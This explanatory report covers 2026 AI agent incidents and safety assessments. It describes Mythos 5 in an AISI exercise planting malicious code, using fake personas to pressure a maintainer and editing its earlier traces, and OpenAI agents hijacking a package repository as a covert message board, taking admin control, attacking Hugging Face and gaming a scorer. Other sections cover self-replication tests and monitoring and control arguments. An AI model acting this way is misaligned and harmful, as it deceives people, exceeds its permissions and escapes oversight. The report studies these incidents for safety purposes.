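### Fake supporters for a real pull request

Two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 17 actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment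 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This time, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe the exercise couldn't be solved within its intended scope. AISI doesn't think the prompt fully explains what happened, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

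In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

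This clearly resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin before the XZ backdoor, but here the maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. Another member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Code review succeeded here, but the test was not very demanding. Jia Tan had done useful work on XZ for more than two years before introducing a harmful change. Mythos 5's attempt took place within four days, from 25 to 28 July, so the maintainer had little reason to trust its new accounts.

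One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. The messages explained how to reuse the accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. This is the closest either set of tests came to something spreading from one agent to another. Text and access passed through an ordinary code-hosting service between runs that AISI had started separately. The agents that picked them up were already running and had the same task, so the first agent had not created any of those agents.

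AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise while it ran. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour.

The AISI case also makes Anthropic's September assessment less reassuring. That assessment found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents, but it covered only Anthropic's own four incidents. In October, Anthropic published a separate assessment of AISI's runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises its finding as severe overreach and dishonesty.

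### Did Mythos 5 think it was a game?

During AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were fictional characters, its lies look more like part of a game than an attempt to hurt anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary so that they can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With each edited summary, they let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

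After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered the questions correctly but kept attacking. With 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

At least in these replays, the model's belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the attack, because it also attacked under conditions where it said, when asked, that a real person would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A developer who tests a coding agent mainly by asking what it would do could miss the problem.

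When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the models in the study sometimes gave invalid reasons like this, but Mythos 5 did so most often.

The gap between answers and actions also appeared in Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though in some it depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked in these tests. This may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test, so its behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks.

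There is still a case for the milder interpretation. Anthropic found no sign in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave some indication of unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. Every follow-up experiment also took place in a simulation, so a model that suspected it was in one would have been right. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

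METR, an outside organization, may eventually settle some of this. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees are permitted to share confidential information with it. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts from its own incident. METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents or AISI's.

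Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior". The name fits an agent that fulfills a request by means its owner never wanted, such as the one that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list. Neither Anthropic nor AISI found any aim beyond finishing the exercise, so neither case is evidence that Mythos 5 aimed to spread. But the security company whose database it entered was as exposed as it would have been to a hostile attacker. A model that attacks only when it judges its targets to be simulated is safe only if it can tell simulated targets from real ones, and Mythos 5 did this poorly.

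### What Mythos 5 managed to publish

The PyPI run shows that an AI agent can put malicious code on a major public registry without human help. Mythos 5 started with no account and no repository access, and published the package in a single run, which, like the others, lasted between 10 and 34 hours. As with hackerbot-claw, this required less access than most coding agents already have.

Several of the defences in earlier cases would not have helped here. Trusted publishing and provenance help protect an established project's name, but this package was new and came from its own publisher's account. Waiting even a day before installing new packages would have worked, because PyPI removed this one within the hour.

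However, publishing a package is much easier than getting people to use it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that no ordinary developer installed this one, whereas ChainDrop began with a library that was already very popular. To reach that many users through normal channels, an agent needs release rights to an existing project or a maintainer's approval. Mythos 5 sought a maintainer's approval in AISI's exercise and did not get it.

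The package was a malicious program for collecting credentials, not a copy of Mythos 5. It contained no model weights, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it could copy itself as the npm worms did. The exercise ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and Anthropic reports that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the first three incidents. The model sent out code and received stolen credentials, but stayed where it was.

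## OpenAI's agents and the internal package repository

In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In the same month, July 2026, agents at OpenAI did this on a far larger scale. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they used an internal package repository, a service that supplies software packages, as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, where many developers get AI models and datasets.

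### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. Agents in a sandbox may still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. Artifactory downloaded packages from public registries and passed them on, so the agents didn't have to contact the registries directly.

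On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own. The shared credentials OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages also let them leave notes, so they didn't need to break into anything. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to stop users from communicating through it.

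The agents later shared ways to reach the internet with each other, and in late June some took administrator control of the repository. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know about the board |
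| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level break-in, after heavy agent activity crashed the repository | OpenAI rebuilt the repository and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the repository's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

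The rebuild erased the message board, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had occasionally rewarded this kind of improvised communication, so the model probably retained the tendency after the repository was cleared.

### Six days at OpenAI

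Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice after they wrote in their drafts that the data had gaps. They spent six days on site in total.

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in, which could have skewed the picture. The later, larger set covered agents that had used the board. To test how complete it was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

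Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), too much for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The choice was awkward because about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. Sol's analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them. They checked what they could by hand but had to rely on Sol for much of the rest. Their message counts are therefore more dependable than their account of the agents' reasoning.

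OpenAI also chose the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators accepted no payment and state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions.

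### A scoring rule that OpenAI didn't use

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which a model must exploit one particular vulnerability in a program. Some tasks are probably impossible because the vulnerability doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Within hours of setting up the July board, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would reject flags obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers at once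 and passed.

OpenAI's technical report describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the attacking agents already had the solutions. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also notes that agents kept attacking days after finding the correct flag.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board during its main phase took part. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general tendency to help other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a deadline. The second agent had no authority to approve anything, but its message worked like a prompt injection. Some agents refused to join,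 and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

### What the agents left for their successors

Each agent could work only until its budget ran out. About ten hours after starting the main board, one agent met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

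On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to keep a program running there because they could create new credentials at any time. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes how even a leftover upload credential can give agents an effective "shared memory space".

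Information, tools and credentials passed through the repository. OpenAI's staff had started the tests, and the board grew because agents already running came across it. The published accounts don't describe any agent copying a model's weights or setting up another working copy of itself. The agents installed small programs on Hugging Face's servers to carry out their commands, while the models stayed on OpenAI's computers.

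### An altered image under a trusted name

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack, and some of it happened after the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. The public depends on OpenAI's account of those later events, although the company says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

One part of this was an attempted supply-chain attack. OpenAI's tests started their target programs from container images stored in Artifactory. From 9 July, agents prepared an altered image and got the repository to store it under the name of a trusted one, so a test that requested the trusted image could have automatically run the altered one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran the image. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents try to make the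 repository deliver altered targets, but never saw them succeed.

The agent made the attempt to take control of the program it had to hack, so that it could finish its task, but an agent trying to plant code through a pipeline could use the same kind of substitution. A deployment check like Google's might have caught the altered image, because such an image would not normally have valid provenance from the expected builder. Checking only the image's name would not have caught it.

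On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of a research computing cluster, read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and stole access tokens for the sandbox environment's build pipeline. This happened after the first alert, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents changed any build, but the tokens may have allowed them to.

### What reached Hugging Face's users

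The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An altered package or model there could have reached many developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean, and had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform).

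The agents got closer to a release than this suggests. On 13 July they changed a private source repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated workflow, which ran code that sent out a signal. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. As in the attacks on GitHub workflows, the code ran before anyone had approved it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove the attackers lacked write access. OpenAI's report shows that they had write access to at least one private repository.

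Hugging Face had found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't realise the agents were its own until a week after the event. On 17 July, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the two companies made the connection three days later. OpenAI asked for help revoking some stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

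### An early form of spread, or a badly isolated sandbox?

There is a case for treating the incident as a precursor to covert spread, even though the agents did everything for the sake of a test score. They began with the ability to install packages, which most coding agents have. They then built a communication channel, restored it within days of losing it, and left behind tools that another model could use. They also put a false image into a software supply chain and ran code in another company's build workflow. Much of this would be useful to an agent that did want to copy itself or plant a backdoor.

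*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the incident was mainly an operational failure. OpenAI let every supposedly isolated agent reach one shared service that had network access. Security engineers have dealt with such problems for over 30 years and design modern sandboxes on the assumption that something will eventually break out.

The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, set some tasks that were probably impossible, and given some agents far larger budgets than its customers get. According to JFrog, the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using its production harness and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

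The agents showed little sign of a drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. They also depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them. Copies running on machines that OpenAI didn't control could have carried on. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

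Horatau's diagnosis explains how the agents found each other, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because companies commonly share one package repository among many builds, and most have not designed it to keep coding agents apart. The incident is strong evidence that instructions and credentials can pass between agents through such a service, but weak evidence that model weights could, since no agent is known to have tried to send them.

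### Repairs to the shared services

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It later removed Artifactory from that research environment. JFrog released fixes to all its customers. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

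Fast patching is not enough when agents can find new flaws in less than two days. The main lesson JFrog draws is to fix vulnerabilities quickly, and it says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But after OpenAI rebuilt the repository on 6 July, agents also needed less than two days to get back onto the internet.

OpenAI's longer-term changes are meant to contain an agent even if it breaks into a service. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. High-risk jobs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system, and two independent layers of network controls enforce this. OpenAI also stopped running the main model and moved its weights into restricted storage.

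OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident. A faster alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June.

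Most companies can't remove their package repository, as OpenAI did, because their builds depend on it. Taking away agents' upload credentials would not be enough. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential before testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. A separate repository for each group of agents would be a stronger barrier, as long as the agents couldn't reach one another through another shared service.

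## Tests of self-replication and assessments of rogue deployment

OpenAI's agents passed messages, tools and credentials to one another in July 2026, but no published account describes any of them copying a model. In May, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had already shown that models could do this under easier conditions. They told agents to break into a second machine and set up a working AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task.

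### From one test machine to another

Each run in the main experiment used two containers on one server. The agent worked in one, which also held a model's weights. The other ran a web application with one deliberate, easily exploited weakness and no defences. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent where the target was and instructed it to break in, find login details, and install the weights and a harness. The agent then worked without help, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

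The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B.

| Agent's model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
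| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Excluding refusals raises the success rate substantially for some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs, compared with about 73% for Opus 4.6. The rates that exclude refusals are better measures of ability. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, so their refusals are weak protection against somebody who keeps asking.

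Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 only in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. The newer model was much better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary engineering work that AI companies want their models to do well.

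Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to one in India. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three steps, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

One successful chain doesn't show that chains would usually continue. In the container tests, copies of Qwen3.5-122B produced another working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, and the population would grow only if the average copy produced more than one. Each attempt also needs a suitable target. The researchers think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers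 that have the right chips, are open to the internet and have a weakness the model can exploit.

Their targets were much easier than that. Real servers usually have several layers of defence, and real web applications rarely store login details where the test targets did. However, the researchers did not train any model for the task or tune the harnesses for the Qwen models, and they think either step could have raised the success rates.

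### Other tests of copying

RepliBench, an earlier test that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides self-replication into tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, setting up a model on new machines, and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

That score makes the model seem closer to full replication than it was, because the model needed only one success in ten attempts to pass a task. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). RepliBench also scored the parts separately. If a model completed each of the four parts half the time, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. Palisade's experiment is stronger evidence because a single run had to cover everything from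 the break-in to a working copy, although the agents didn't have to find or pay for a machine.

In another 2025 experiment, Pan and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target, so it did not have to break in. The agent replicated itself in 70% of attempts.

In Palisade's experiment, people told the agent to replicate, so the success rates don't indicate whether a model would try without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 AISI report that found no spontaneous attempts, although AISI's measure of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. In a 2024 experiment, however, Greenblatt and colleagues provoked attempts by training Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

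*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) examines models that replicate by writing the code and training text that produce their offspring, rather than by copying their weights. Most of the experiments use tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, because the researchers have to rebuild them in every generation. A large model could not easily replicate this way, since training one takes far more computing power than running a finished copy.

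No one seems to have published a repeat of Palisade's full experiment with the stronger models released since. Replication has also become less important in companies' safety rules. Anthropic originally treated it as a threshold for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds in February 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

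### Public weights and guarded weights

Anyone can download Qwen. The researchers had put a copy on the agent's own machine, and nobody was trying to stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights again from Hugging Face instead of sending that copy.

AI companies try to protect the weights of their best models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page includes security plans from October 2024, under which staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and using a physical security device. Anthropic also planned mandatory review of production code, automatic detection of access to critical assets, records of where software packages came from, and a rule that staff computers run only approved software. The plans were non-binding, but many of the measures were already in place.

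A coding agent normally sends requests to a model service and gets answers back, so it doesn't need permission to open the file containing the model's weights. Palisade's agents had access to the weights from the start, but an agent without it would have to gain that access before it could exfiltrate itself.

The experiment also didn't involve a build pipeline. The agents broke into a machine and sent files to it directly, without proposing a change, persuading a reviewer or publishing a package. The 81% figure therefore doesn't show how often an agent could get a copy of itself through a reviewed build. A pull request that added a model's weights to the invoicing library would be so large that even an inattentive reviewer would probably question it.

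An AI company's own deployment pipeline is different because it routinely moves weights onto servers, so a large file would not look out of place there. The company would need to check that somebody had approved the job, as Google's deployment rule requires for ordinary programs.

### How large a model is

A model's size on disk is roughly the number of its parameters (its individual weights) multiplied by the bytes that store each one. At a common precision of 16 bits, a parameter takes two bytes. A model with 122 billion parameters therefore takes

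122,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 244,000,000,000 bytes, or 244 GB.

Storing a model's parameters at lower precision makes the file smaller. Air and colleagues report that their agents moved about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B, which is roughly one byte per parameter. The model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters to produce each token, but a working copy needs all of them.

Anthropic takes advantage of this size by capping how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. A transfer takes at least as long as the file's size divided by the permitted rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a company allows one megabyte per second.

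| What leaves | Size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| A program the size of the ChainDrop worm | 0.73 MB | Under a second |
| The Qwen weights in Palisade's experiment | 119 GB | 33 hours |
| A 122-billion-parameter model at two bytes each | 244 GB | 68 hours |
| A model of two terabytes | 2,000 GB | 23 days |

Without such a cap, Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes for each complete replication.

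A cap need not disrupt the company's ordinary business much, because a model's answers are small. A thousand words of English take up about six kilobytes, so even this low limit would let out more than 150 such answers every second. A cap is less practical for most other companies, since they may have good reasons to send large files. It also can't protect weights that are already public.

### When the weights stay behind

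A harness that calls a hosted model doesn't have to copy the weights, so their size isn't a problem. Each request and answer is mostly text, so limits on outgoing data would hardly slow it down. The hosting company has to control access to the model instead. It can close accounts, limit how much each one uses, and watch for misuse.

A rogue internal deployment might not send anything out of the company. To detect one, the company would need to know which identity made each request to its model service and who approved each job on its chips.

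### METR's assessment of four companies

METR examined this internal risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and whether one could survive attempts to find and stop it.

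METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

In assessing agents' means, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. This fits the July incident at OpenAI, where agents had the technical skill to break into another company but discussed their work on a message board.

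Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. So the plausible motive for a rogue deployment was mostly to complete the current task by almost any means. An agent could start one to get more computing power for the task, for example, but it would have little reason to maintain it after the task ended.

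The reassuring half of METR's conclusion assumes that a company is actively looking for rogue deployments. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for weeks because nobody followed up far enough on several warnings that reached staff. The incident doesn't fit METR's definition neatly, since OpenAI had started the agents itself and only their conduct was unauthorised. But it suggests that a deployment with little ability to resist a determined investigation could still last a long time if nobody started one.

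METR acknowledges that any company could have left the exercise without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, and that companies could have this information removed or made anonymous. METR disclosed these removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its working relationships, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. But unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

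The upper limit METR gave in its spring assessment may also no longer hold for the models companies use now. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a second assessment of this kind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

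### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also assesses its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) gave the company's first rating of the risk that a model's misaligned actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026 gave nearly the same rating, and the company's later documents allow a comparison over ten months.

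| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2 | Low |

A summary in the system card Anthropic released with Mythos 5 (2026) originally gave the June risk rating as "low", which the company corrected to "very low" on 25 June. Its August report, published seven weeks later, intentionally rated the risk "low".

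In February and April, Anthropic focused on actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, for example by half or more. The ratings do not estimate how often an agent misbehaves. A backdoor that exposed the invoicing library's users would be serious for them but would barely change the likelihood of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's definition also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations, but in April it excluded honest mistakes while still counting plainly undesirable actions whose dangers the model hadn't intended. The ratings are therefore only roughly comparable, although both documents, like the August one, list code backdoors, self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment as separate pathways.

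In the April document, Anthropic had already warned that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think the errors created significant risks for that model, but it considered the standard of care too low for more capable ones. It also said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

In August, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the rating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the company's individual arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had caught a model trying to escape or plant a backdoor for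 its successors.

The report was partly out of date when it appeared. The Next Web notes that Anthropic published it on 14 August but covered only the period up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July tests. So the company's later findings about biased reasoning, recklessness and dishonesty in Mythos 5 could not have influenced the August rating.

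### One attempt or many

The August report uses different arguments for reversible and irreversible harm. For most reversible harm from internal use, according to the LessWrong summary, Anthropic argues that a model that wanted to cause it would probably try many times, with many of the attempts happening where the company monitors its models, so staff would detect at least one and then deal with the problem.

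Suppose monitoring has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt. If a model makes ten attempts, the chance that the company catches at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Even mediocre monitoring can be enough if the model tries repeatedly and harm would occur only after many attempts.

Anthropic treats self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment as the main routes to irreversible harm. A single success could be enough, so a 50% chance of catching each attempt would be much less reassuring here. The company argues that it would probably detect either and limit the damage before a catastrophe. That is a strong claim for self-exfiltration, because the company no longer controls the machines running the weights once they have left.

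Code backdoors appear to be grouped with the reversible harms. That makes more sense for a flaw in Anthropic's own code, which later reviews can find and staff can remove before anyone uses it, than for a flaw in software that other people have already installed. Withdrawing the bad version of the invoicing library wouldn't recover addresses somebody had already copied from a customer's server.

### How much depends on noticing

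Anthropic's most important claim in August was that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Many of its other arguments depend on this one, because finding no sign of a dangerous aim is fairly good evidence that there isn't one if models can't hide well, but much weaker evidence if they can.

Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less likely. He is more sceptical about what Anthropic would notice, because the company missed real break-ins during its own security tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review. This objection is persuasive, but it doesn't apply equally to every system. Anthropic may monitor access to its weights more closely than it monitored those tests.

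Mowshowitz is also unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from exfiltrating themselves. He sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would cause little harm. Anthropic is keeping Model 2 for internal use, which reduces the risk from customers but gives outsiders little chance to test it.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the list of eight pathways. Anthropic chose them itself and then explained why each was unlikely to lead to catastrophe, which does little to rule out dangers the company hadn't thought of. The July incident at OpenAI supports this criticism, since agents caused much of the harm incidentally while pursuing a test score, without anything like the deliberate malice that some of the pathways seem to require. Mowshowitz still agrees with the overall rating of "low" and welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed.

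The LessWrong summary is also appreciative but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". As an example, it says the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient rests only on Anthropic having tried its best to think of others.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could test the company's reasoning but not independently check its facts. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the company also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for models as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models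 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
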